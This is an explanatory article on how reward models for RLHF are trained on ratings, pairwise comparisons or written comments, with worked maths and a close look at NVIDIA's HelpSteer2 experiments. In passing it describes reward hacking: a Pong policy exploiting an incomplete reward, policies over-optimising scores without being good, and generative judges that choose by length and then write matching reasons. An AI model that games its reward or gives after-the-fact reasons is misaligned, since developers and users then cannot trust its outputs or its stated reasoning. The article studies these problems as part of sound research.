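# Training Reward Models on Overall Ratings or on Free-Text Feedback

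## Reward models and the feedback they are trained on

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs. Developers use these scores in place of a person's approval to train a second model, the policy, which produces the outputs. Training changes the policy until its outputs score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it helped make chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude usable.

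Nobody can write down a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone, though most people recognise either when they read it. There are far too many outputs for people to judge every one while the policy learns. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They had people judge less than 1% of the systems' interactions with their environments and trained a model to predict the judgements for the rest. With 900 judgements, given in under an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

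The usual procedure for language models follows the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. Next, the fine-tuned GPT-3, called the policy, answered 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to produce higher-scoring answers. Developers can repeat the process with new answers and new judgements. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

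In the last step the policy learns only from the score, so it does not learn behaviour that the score fails to reward. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they trained a reward model for the video game Pong only on judgements from the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, repeating the same volley over and over. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against a related problem, over-optimisation, in which a policy finds outputs that score well without being good. They subtracted a penalty from the reward as the policy moved away from its starting point. The penalty limits the damage from a bad score but does not supply information missing from the judgements.

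### One answer, judged in five ways

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Answer A gives a correct time, six minutes, at the end of three paragraphs on the history of egg cookery. Answer B reads "Six minutes, then into cold water." An annoyed reader might judge answer A like this:

| Form of feedback | What the reader gives |
|---|---|
| Thumb | Down |
| Overall rating | 2 out of 5 |
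| Attribute ratings | Correctness 5 out of 5; verbosity 5 out of 5 (very wordy) |
| Pairwise comparison | B is much better than A |
| Comment | "The time is right, but I had to read about the Romans to find it." |

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is an overall rating with two levels. A thumbs-down on instructions for boiling an egg doesn't show whether the reader disliked the length or ended up with a hard egg. Attribute ratings can distinguish these complaints, but only if the rating form already includes verbosity. A pairwise comparison requires a second response, and it can also record how strongly the rater prefers one over the other. Some interfaces use a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, while Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to choose one.

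A comment is any free-text feedback on an output. A comment that describes the output's strengths and faults is a critique, and one that explains a rating or comparison is a rationale. The egg comment is a little of both.

Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that nearly everyone in practice trains on pairwise comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary data. He describes written critiques and other finer-grained feedback as a richer signal that is harder to collect and that developers seldom use extensively. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, also gave overall ratings from 1 to 7 and yes-or-no labels for faults such as made-up facts, but the reward model learned from their rankings.

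### Two ways to turn judgements into training

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, $r_\theta(x, y)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Training adjusts these parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the human judgements.

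If the feedback is a rating $s$, the model can simply try to predict it. This makes it a regression reward model, and the standard loss is the squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \big(r_\theta(x, y) - s\big)^2$$

The training algorithm averages the squared error over all the rated answers. Suppose the model predicts 3.5 for answer A, which the reader rated 2. The error is 1.5, so the loss is 2.25. If training lowers the prediction to 2.5, the loss falls to 0.25. If a second reader, who enjoys food history, rates the same answer 4, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts 3, the mean of the two ratings. The loss there is still 1, and training moves the prediction towards 3 even though neither reader gave that score.

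A comparison supplies no target number, only an order. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the two by assuming that the probability of preferring one answer depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred (the winner), $y_l$ is the other one (the loser), and the sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The symbol $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the reward to an Elo rating in chess, where the gap in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

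$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the model gives answer B a reward of 1.5 and answer A a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, the predicted probability that the reader prefers B is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is about 0.31. If the rewards were swapped, the difference would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Equal rewards give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. Training therefore raises the reward of the answer the human chose relative to the other, most strongly when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

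The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and a reward of 1.5 is neither good nor bad in itself. Ouyang and colleagues had to shift their rewards afterwards so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. The plain loss also ignores the strength of a preference, treating "much better" the same as "better". Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, add that a person weighs helpfulness, correctness, safety and tone together, but the model receives one relative label that doesn't show which quality decided it. An overall rating has the same limitation.

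A contractor who ranks nine answers produces 36 pairs, many of which share an answer. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling these pairs in with pairs from other prompts made the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt together. People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted probability of any choice below 95%, however far apart the rewards are.

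### Why comparisons became the default

Before 2017, researchers who trained text generators with reinforcement learning often used word overlap with a reference text as the reward. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts that the resulting models produced clumsy text with high scores. Christiano and colleagues, working on simulated robots and Atari games, used human judgement instead of a formula. They asked people for comparisons rather than absolute scores, mainly because the comparisons were more consistent.

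They also tested whether training on comparisons works better than training on scores. On the robot tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons did much better than one that learned to predict scores, probably because the scores varied widely in scale. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. But the scores came from the tasks' own reward functions, not from people, so the test is evidence about the two losses and not about human ratings.

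*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes how the method then moved to language. A 2019 project had people pick the best of four texts, a 2020 project had them choose between two summaries, and InstructGPT followed. The convention for judging chat answers therefore goes back to a choice that suited one-second clips of robots.

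### Reward models that write before they judge

The reward models described so far return only a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a critique, or a list of criteria with a judgement on each, before it gives a verdict, which may be a score for one answer or a choice between two. Because the text varies from one run to the next, developers can also sample several critiques and combine their verdicts by voting, one of the methods in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025). A person can read the critique to see the stated reasons for the verdict, though these may not be the real ones. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, warn that a model rewarded in training only for the right verdict can pick a winner on length or style and then write reasons to match. The model writes the critiques itself, and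 it can learn from human choices alone, without seeing any human comments on the answers.

### What benchmark accuracy measures

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on pairs of answers it did not see in training. Each item in *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The model scores each answer separately and is correct if the chosen one scores higher. Accuracy is the percentage of items the model gets right, and guessing yields 50%. The size of the gap does not matter, so rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 count the same as rewards of 0.51 and 0.50.

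A reward model's measured accuracy depends heavily on who chose the preferred answers. Two InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy (69.6% for other contractors). Because of such disagreement, Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on older test sets at 60 to 70%. They therefore built many of their own pairs around checkable differences, such as a bug in code. This makes high accuracy possible, but the test then covers less of taste, where written comments might add the most.

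RewardBench has since become too easy, with scores close to the maximum according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), asks the model to find the one correct answer among four, so guessing yields 25%. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. One area, Ties, is scored differently and has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, a good reward model should prefer any right answer to any wrong one, without strongly favouring some right answers over others. Models score about 20 points lower than on the first version, and the best one at publication reached 84.1%.

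Which reward model looks better can depend on the benchmark. Chen and colleagues compared a conventional reward model with 27 billion parameters to their own generative model with 8 billion. The conventional model scored higher on RewardBench, 93.8% to 87.2%, but the generative model scored higher on RM-Bench, 75.7% to 67.3%. RM-Bench is designed to detect models that can be swayed by style.

High accuracy also doesn't guarantee a good policy. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 existing answers, benchmark scores closely tracked the quality of the picks (a correlation of 0.87). Scores were much less closely related to policy quality when they used 17 reward models to train policies. Reward models with scores anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies, and some top scorers hardly helped when they were derived from a different base model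 than the policy. They conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. In a lecture, Lambert calls it "a proxy for a proxy". A gain of a point or two from adding comments to the training data is therefore only modest evidence that the comments help, and weaker evidence than a policy that people like better.

Whether comments are worth collecting depends first on whether they contain usable information that ratings and comparisons of the same outputs lack. A human learns more from the reader's remark about the Romans than from "2 out of 5", but a reward model or a policy may not, and a few attribute ratings might have served the same purpose more cheaply. Some readers also give answer A 5 out of 5 and write that they gave up halfway through. In such a score–comment contradiction, a developer has to decide whether to trust the number, trust the words, or treat the disagreement itself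 as information.

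## What a single overall rating keeps and loses

A reader who gives an answer 3 out of 4 has noticed several things about it, decided how much each one matters, and settled on a number. A simple model treats the rating as a weighted sum of qualities, rounded to the nearest point on the scale:

$$s = \mathrm{round}\big(w_1 q_1 + w_2 q_2 + \dots + w_n q_n\big)$$

Each $q$ is the reader's score for one quality of the answer, and each $w$ is the weight the reader gives that quality. The weights add up to 1. The sum simplifies real judgement and handles some cases badly, such as a dangerous error that ruins an answer however brief and polite it is. But it is good enough to show what happens when preferences with many dimensions are, in Lambert's phrase, "squashed into one number".

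### Three different answers, one rating

Suppose accuracy and brevity are each scored from 0 to 4. One reader weights accuracy 0.7 and brevity 0.3, and another weights them equally.

| Accuracy | Brevity | Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | First reader's rating | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3.1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.3 | 3 | 3.5 |

The first reader gives all three answers a 3. A developer would want to shorten the top one and check the facts in the bottom one, but couldn't tell that from the ratings. This reader gives a 3 to seven of the 25 possible combinations, from perfect accuracy with no brevity to middling accuracy with perfect brevity.

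With equal weights, the sums are half a point apart and the wordy answer drops from second place to last. Two of these sums fall on a rounding boundary, so the second reader's ratings are 3, 3 and 4 if halves round up, or 2, 3 and 3 if they round down. With weights of 0.45 and 0.55, the ratings are 2, 3 and 4 under either rule. The middle answer gets a 3 from every reader, whatever the weights, so a single 3 doesn't reveal the weights, just as it doesn't reveal the qualities.

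### Counting in bits

In information theory, a choice among $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most 1 bit, and a five-point rating at most about 2.3. If all 25 combinations of accuracy and brevity are equally common, identifying one of them takes 4.6 bits. The first reader's rating supplies 2.1 bits, less than half.

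Ratings carry as much information as possible only if people use every option equally often. If 90% of ratings are thumbs up and the rest are thumbs down, each rating carries about 0.47 bits on average, instead of the maximum of 1 bit. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated the movements of simulated robots using between 4 and 12 rating classes, and some participants put only one recording in certain classes.

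A comment can carry far more information than a rating. If a reader chose each of 20 words freely from a vocabulary of 10,000, the comment would carry about 266 bits, more than a hundred times the maximum for a five-point rating. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) claims that numerical rewards capture far less information than verbal feedback. But most of those 266 bits reflect the choice of wording rather than the judgement. "Right, but far too long" and "Correct answer, needs trimming" share no words but express the same judgement.

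A fairer count ignores the wording. Suppose a comment can praise, criticise or skip each of ten qualities. That allows $3^{10}$ = 59,049 different messages, or just under 16 bits. A comment that praises or criticises exactly one of the ten has 20 possible messages, or 4.3 bits. That is still more than a five-point rating, but about twice as much rather than a hundred times. (Some comments do contain things that no list of qualities would cover. The complaint about the Romans in the egg answer also shows which paragraphs to cut.)

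The number of bits in a piece of feedback also doesn't determine how useful it is. *LILO* (2025) describes a system that searches for the option a person likes best, and tests how much different kinds of feedback speed up the search. A single message in ordinary language could help more than as many as 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons. It could also help more than the same number of exact readings of the true utility, even though an exact number can hold many more bits than a comparison. This is possible because a sentence can rule out a whole region of options, while each reading describes only one. The 8 to 16 figure is the top of the range, and it doesn't account for the effort of writing the message, which the paper acknowledges is hard to compare with the effort of rating.

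### Recovering the weights from many ratings

These losses apply to each label individually. A reward model trains on thousands of labels, which together can contain information that no single label does.

Go back to the first reader, and suppose a developer knows the qualities of each answer but not the reader's weights. Call the weight on accuracy $w$, so that the weight on brevity is $1 - w$. The answer with accuracy 4 and brevity 1 has the sum $4w + (1 - w) = 1 + 3w$. Its rating of 3 means that this sum lies between 2.5 and 3.5, so $w$ lies between 0.5 and about 0.83. The other two answers in the table don't narrow the range. Now the reader rates two more:

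- Accuracy 4 and brevity 0 gives the sum $4w$. The reader's rating is 3, so $w$ is at least 0.625.
- Accuracy 4 and brevity 2 gives the sum $2 + 2w$. The rating is 3 again, so $w$ is below 0.75.

After five identical ratings, the developer knows that the weight is between 0.625 and 0.75. The true value is 0.7.

Real readers are inconsistent, so researchers use linear regression, which finds the weights that predict the ratings with the smallest squared error. A little inconsistency reduces the error from rounding. If a reader's impression of an answer varies around 3.4, they will sometimes rate it 4 instead of 3, so the average of many such ratings moves from 3 towards 3.4.

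Comparisons can reveal weights in much the same way. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. GPT-4 labelled the answers for 24 features, such as whether they agreed with the user. The data were enough to estimate how most of these features separately affected people's choices.

The features don't need names. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes learning a common set of features from many people's comparisons, then freezing them and learning only the weights for each new person. It uses comparisons partly because people often can't fully explain why they prefer one behaviour to another. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) finds that a small number of judgements is enough to learn a new user's weights once the features are fixed. But few datasets have several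 people judging the same pair of answers, so many of its experiments used language models to simulate human users.

So a developer with enough ratings of sufficiently varied answers may learn what a reader cares about without collecting any comments, but this can take many ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) estimated weights from the ratings of 1,396 people who had talked to several chatbots. Pooling everyone's ratings gave clear weights, with length the heaviest. The method failed for individuals, who had a median of six conversations each. Weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations had almost no relation to those from the other half (an average correlation of 0.021). People did differ in stable ways, and the paper's simulations showed that such a low correlation is expected with so few conversations.

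### When length and detail rise together

Collecting more ratings doesn't help separate the weights of two qualities that always vary together. Suppose length and detail have the same score for every answer in a dataset. Regression can then recover only the sum of their weights. If that sum is 0.8, a reader who weights length 0.2 and detail 0.6 gives the same ratings as one who weights length 0.6 and detail 0.2, and the same ratings as one who dislikes detail and weights length 1.0 and detail −0.2.

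In practice the correlation is seldom perfect, and then the problem is one of cost. With two qualities whose correlation is $\rho$, the variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

compared with uncorrelated qualities. At a correlation of 0.9, a developer needs about five times as many ratings for the same precision. At 0.99 it takes about fifty times as many.

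The sycophancy study had this problem with two of its 24 features, which recorded explicit and implicit agreement with the user. The estimates of their effects were negatively correlated, and the paper warns that both may be unreliable. In *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026), a regression on Amazon reviews of software gave length a weight of 0.79 and gave expertise (−0.10) and specificity (−0.07) slightly negative weights. Few people would say they value a review less because it is expert and specific. Regression could easily produce weights like these if the longer reviews were also the more expert ones, though the weights alone don't prove that this was the cause.

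Asking for attribute ratings doesn't fully solve the problem, because people's scores for different qualities can rise together. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a reward model to predict 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and found that most were highly correlated with verbosity. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, choosing the multiple so that the correlation fell to zero. This stops the reward model from favouring length through the other attributes, but it also removes any credit that longer answers had earned by being more useful.

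Confusing length with detail matters most once a policy starts training on the reward. In the original data, long answers were also detailed, so it made little difference which quality the reward model favoured. But a policy can write long answers with no detail, and a reward model that favours length will score them highly. A comment such as "long, but I needed all of it" would help to separate the two qualities. Ratings would also help if some of the rated answers were deliberately written to be short and detailed and others to be long and empty, so the problem comes as much from the choice of answers as from the form of the feedback.

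### Raters with different aims

Regression also assumes that all raters share one set of weights. If half the raters weight accuracy and brevity 0.7 and 0.3, and the other half 0.3 and 0.7, a regression on all their ratings gives 0.5 and 0.5, which matches neither group. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that standard RLHF averages over people in this way and gives inaccurate rewards for subgroups. They instead infer a hidden variable for each user and make the reward depend on it.

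*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats such differences as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but isn't part of the reward model's input. The rater's identity is hidden context if the developer pools everyone's judgements anonymously. The rater's mood and the question they were trying to answer are also hidden context.

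Their main result concerns the Bradley–Terry model. If people with different aims supply the comparisons, the learned rewards put the answers in the order of their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. The Borda count of an answer is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. The reason lies in how the model fits the data. When every pair comes up equally often and there is plenty of data, the best fit satisfies this condition for each answer $a$:

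$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c)$$

The left side is the sum of an answer's predicted chances of beating each other answer $c$, and the right side is the sum of its actual chances. The model matches this total for each answer, but it may get individual pairings wrong.

Suppose people compare three answers to the egg question. One gives only the time, one adds a line on method, and one adds both the method and the history. Sixty per cent of them want the shortest answer. The other 40 per cent want the method, even if the history comes with it.

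| Answer | Order for 60% of readers | Order for 40% of readers | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 1st | 3rd | 60% |
| Time and method | 2nd | 1st | 70% |
| Time, method and history | 3rd | 2nd | 20% |

Time and method wins 40% of its comparisons with time only and all of its comparisons with the answer that includes the history, an average of 70%. It therefore gets the highest reward, although 60% of readers prefer time only. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these figures gives rewards of about 0.31 for time and method, 0 for time only and −1.24 for the answer with the history. The model predicts that 58% of readers will choose time and method over time only, but only 40% do.

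A compromise that nobody ranks last may well be a good choice for a chatbot, but whether it wins depends on which answers happened to be in the dataset. Without the answer that includes the history, the answer that gives only the time wins by 60% to 40%.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. If 80% of its users come from richer families and each lose 1 point of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 10, mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2 points. Yet users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives that answer the higher reward.

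Least-squares regression on the true utilities would estimate each answer's average utility and score the answer that mentions the grant higher. This is an advantage of ratings over comparisons, but a five-point scale can remove it. Suppose richer students rate the answer with the grant 4 and the one without it 5, and poorer students rate them 5 and 1. Both answers then average 4.2, because the poorer students, who care most, can't rate above 5 or below 1.

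The two methods can agree. The researchers prove that comparisons rank answers in the same order as average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each answer. They also prove that comparisons alone can't recover that order in general, even with unlimited data. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) likewise argue that choices between two answers are not enough when raters differ in unrecorded ways, and that developers need preferences over three.

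Hidden context has measurable effects on reward models trained on real data. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on the whole, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 3.7% of cases, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness data and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

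They then trained a version that predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer, and judged answers by the low end of the range. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The missing information was which question the rater had been asked to judge, and a label with two values would have supplied it. A written comment can also reveal such context ("my family can't afford the fees"), but only if the rater thinks to mention it.

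### Turning scores into pairs

Some datasets contain detailed scores that developers discard before training. UltraFeedback gives each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, plus scores on the same scale for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To train a Bradley–Terry model, developers usually reduce two answers to a winner and a loser, using either the overall score or the average of the other four. The two answers' ten scores could hold up to 23 bits of information, while the resulting label holds at most one. Wang and colleagues object that a pair with scores of 1 and 5 then gets the same label as a pair with 2 and 3, and they see no justification for assuming that this loss is harmless.

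When many people make fresh choices between two answers, the Bradley–Terry model can recover the size of the gap from how often they choose each one. If 95% choose one answer, the model learns a bigger difference than if 55% do. But a developer who converts stored scores into choices always picks the answer with the higher score, so a 3 beats a 2 every time, just as a 5 beats a 1.

Wang and colleagues kept the scores and trained a regression model on them. They also argued that the weight given to each score should depend on the prompt, since safety should count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a maths problem, so they trained a small network to set the weights. Their model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for a Bradley–Terry model of the same size. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scores, because their model also had adjustable weights and more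 training data, including pairs from ten datasets. HelpSteer2 allows a more direct test because it has both ratings and comparisons of the same responses.

### What people leave out of comments

Comments also lose information, but less predictably, because readers choose what to discuss in a comment, whereas a rating form has the same question for everyone. In *Attribute Sentiment Scoring With Online Text Reviews*, Chakraborty, Kim and Sudhir (2019) found that Yelp reviewers discuss some attributes of a restaurant and stay silent on others. The reviewers wrote to inform others and to vent or praise, and their choice of topics didn't follow how important the attributes were to them.

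A diner who doesn't mention hygiene in a review may have found the kitchen clean, may not have looked, or may not care. The researchers modeled reviewers' motives to fill in the missing attribute scores, and this changed the restaurants' attribute ratings enough to matter to a manager.

The same thing can happen with the accurate but wordy answer from the start. The reader puts 0.7 of the weight on accuracy but assumes a chatbot knows how long to boil an egg, so the reader writes only "too long". A learner that measures importance by counting complaints would put all the weight on brevity. A policy trained on those weights might give shorter and less accurate answers, and readers would start to complain about accuracy only then.

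Accuracy can affect a rating even if the reader doesn't mention it or notice its influence. A rating also records how the good and bad points balanced out, which many comments don't. A reader who writes "Accurate but long" might give the answer a 3 or a 2. If the comment shows that accuracy was 4 and brevity 1, a rating of 3 narrows the weight on accuracy to between 0.5 and 0.83, as in the calculation above, which neither the comment nor the rating could do alone.

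## HelpSteer2: ratings, comparisons and written reasons for the same responses

Most datasets contain either ratings or comparisons, so testing one against the other usually also means comparing different prompts, responses and annotators. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA removed most of these differences in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) by having annotators rate two responses to a prompt, compare them, and write down the reason for their choice. The researchers then trained reward models on each kind of feedback, always starting from the same language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

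### Collecting and filtering the judgements

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) published ratings of two responses to each of 10,681 prompts, a few months before the comparisons and written reasons came out. Most of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations, and NVIDIA's language models wrote most of the responses. About 1,000 annotators in the United States scored the responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness serves as the overall rating, and the other four are attribute ratings.

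After rating both responses, the annotators chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", which the researchers coded as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. Annotators could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't call a tie. Under the guidelines, following instructions came first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators explained their choices in a free-text box, writing about four sentences on average.

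Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three judgements closest to each other, took their mean and rounded it to a whole number. They dropped pairs whose three closest judgements spanned more than two points, about 10% of the total. For example, a pair judged −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because the closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. They also dropped the 22% of pairs whose mean rounded to zero, such as a pair with judgements of −1, −1 and 1. This left 7,118 pairs.

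Together, these rules remove every pair whose three kept judgements disagree about which response is better. Annotators could not choose zero, so three judgements that favour different responses either span more than two points or consist only of −1s and 1s, whose mean rounds to zero. A pair can still remain when a dropped fourth judgement favoured the other response. If the judgements are −3, 1, 1 and 2, the filter keeps the last three and records that Response 2 is slightly better, although one annotator thought Response 1 was much better.

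The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw comparisons, 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after they dropped the zeros. Most of this rise follows from the method, because removing the judgements that disagree leaves the ones that agree. The filtering did raise scores on RewardBench, though that benchmark doesn't test whether a model recognises that people disagree. The best model scored 93.7 with the filtering, 92.7 when the researchers kept the pairs with a wide span, and 92.3 when they also used every judgement instead of the closest three.

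### Equal ratings, different preferences

The comparisons closely follow the ratings. They have a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings between the two responses, and in 93% of strong preferences the ratings differ by three or four points. Some of this agreement may come from the procedure, because an annotator who has just rated one response 4 and the other 1 is unlikely to prefer the lower-rated one.

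But annotators had a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that comparisons separate responses more finely than a five-point scale. They're probably right, but the 45.5% figure overstates the effect. If three people each picked a response at random as "slightly better", all three would favour the same one a quarter of the time, and keeping the closest three out of four or five raises that share. The guidelines also told annotators to prefer the shorter response when two were otherwise tied, which would make them agree even when the responses were equally good.

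A model already trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench. Its score stayed about the same (92.9) after further training on pairs derived from those ratings, but further training on the real comparisons raised it to 93.7.

They also used both sets of pairs to train policies by direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's and the score is corrected for length, the policy trained on real comparisons scored 40.4% and the one trained on converted ratings scored 32.6%. So the comparisons contained useful information that the ratings of the same responses lacked.

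### Two ways to use the strength of a preference

Wang and colleagues tested two losses that, unlike the plain Bradley–Terry loss, use the strength of the preference, $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3. If $\Delta$ is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other, the margin loss, which earlier researchers had introduced, is

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

and the scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced themselves, is

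$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

The scaled loss has the same effect as putting a "much better" pair into the training data three times. The margin loss instead asks for a larger gap between the rewards. Here is how the three losses compare when annotators called one response much better, so that $m = 3$:

| Model's prediction | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
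| Right, with a gap of 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Right, with a gap of 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| Wrong, with a gap of 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The slope of the loss, rather than its value, determines how strongly training corrects the model. The slope has size $\sigma(-\Delta)$ for the plain loss, $\sigma(m - \Delta)$ for the margin loss and $m\,\sigma(-\Delta)$ for the scaled loss. In the bottom row, the slopes are 0.95, 1.00 and 2.86, so the margin loss corrects a bad mistake only slightly more strongly than the plain loss, while the scaled loss corrects it three times as strongly as the plain loss. In the top row, the slopes are 0.05, 0.50 and 0.14, so the margin loss keeps correcting the model on a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide gap.

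### Scores on RewardBench

RewardBench averages scores from four categories, including Chat-Hard, which tests whether a reward model can tell a great response from a good one, and Reasoning, which covers mathematics and code.

| Training data | Overall | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 95.8 |
| All five ratings | 92.4 | 85.5 | 95.1 |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |
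| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.8 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 | 85.7 | 96.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 | 85.7 | 98.1 |
| Full written justifications | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Verdicts only ("Response 1" or "Response 2") | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |

Ratings and comparisons did about equally well once the loss took account of how strong each preference was. Using both worked best, but only when the model was trained on helpfulness ratings first and comparisons second, which gave 93.7. The reverse order gave 92.2. The researchers then raised the 93.7 to 94.1 by moving the model's weights further in the direction the second stage of training had changed them. This was the highest score among more than 140 models on the public leaderboard on 1 October 2024.

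Differences of less than a point in this table don't mean much. With about 3,000 items, a score near 93 has a standard error of about half a point. The researchers also used RewardBench to choose among saved versions of each model and to set the weights that combine the five ratings into one score. Some training prompts shared phrases with RewardBench, and retraining without those prompts lowered the 93.7 score to 93.3. The ratings and comparisons also don't cover exactly the same responses, because the filters for the comparisons removed more of the data. None of this is enough to explain the five-point gap between helpfulness ratings and full justifications.

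### Why the written reasons did not help

To train on the justifications, Wang and colleagues gave the model a prompt and two responses and taught it to reproduce what an annotator had written. The loss is the one used to train language models in general:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid x, y_1, y_2, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the justification, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses. At test time the model writes its own justification, which ends with a sentence naming the better response.

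The researchers then removed parts of this set-up to see what mattered. Using one justification per pair instead of up to three lowered the score from 88.1 to 86.1. Separately, leaving out copies of the data with the two responses swapped lowered it from 88.1 to 86.8. Training only on the sentence with the verdict gave 88.4, and training on the bare label gave 90.0. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether these last two runs kept the extra justifications and the swapped copies. If they didn't, the bare label was at a disadvantage and still scored higher than the full written justifications.

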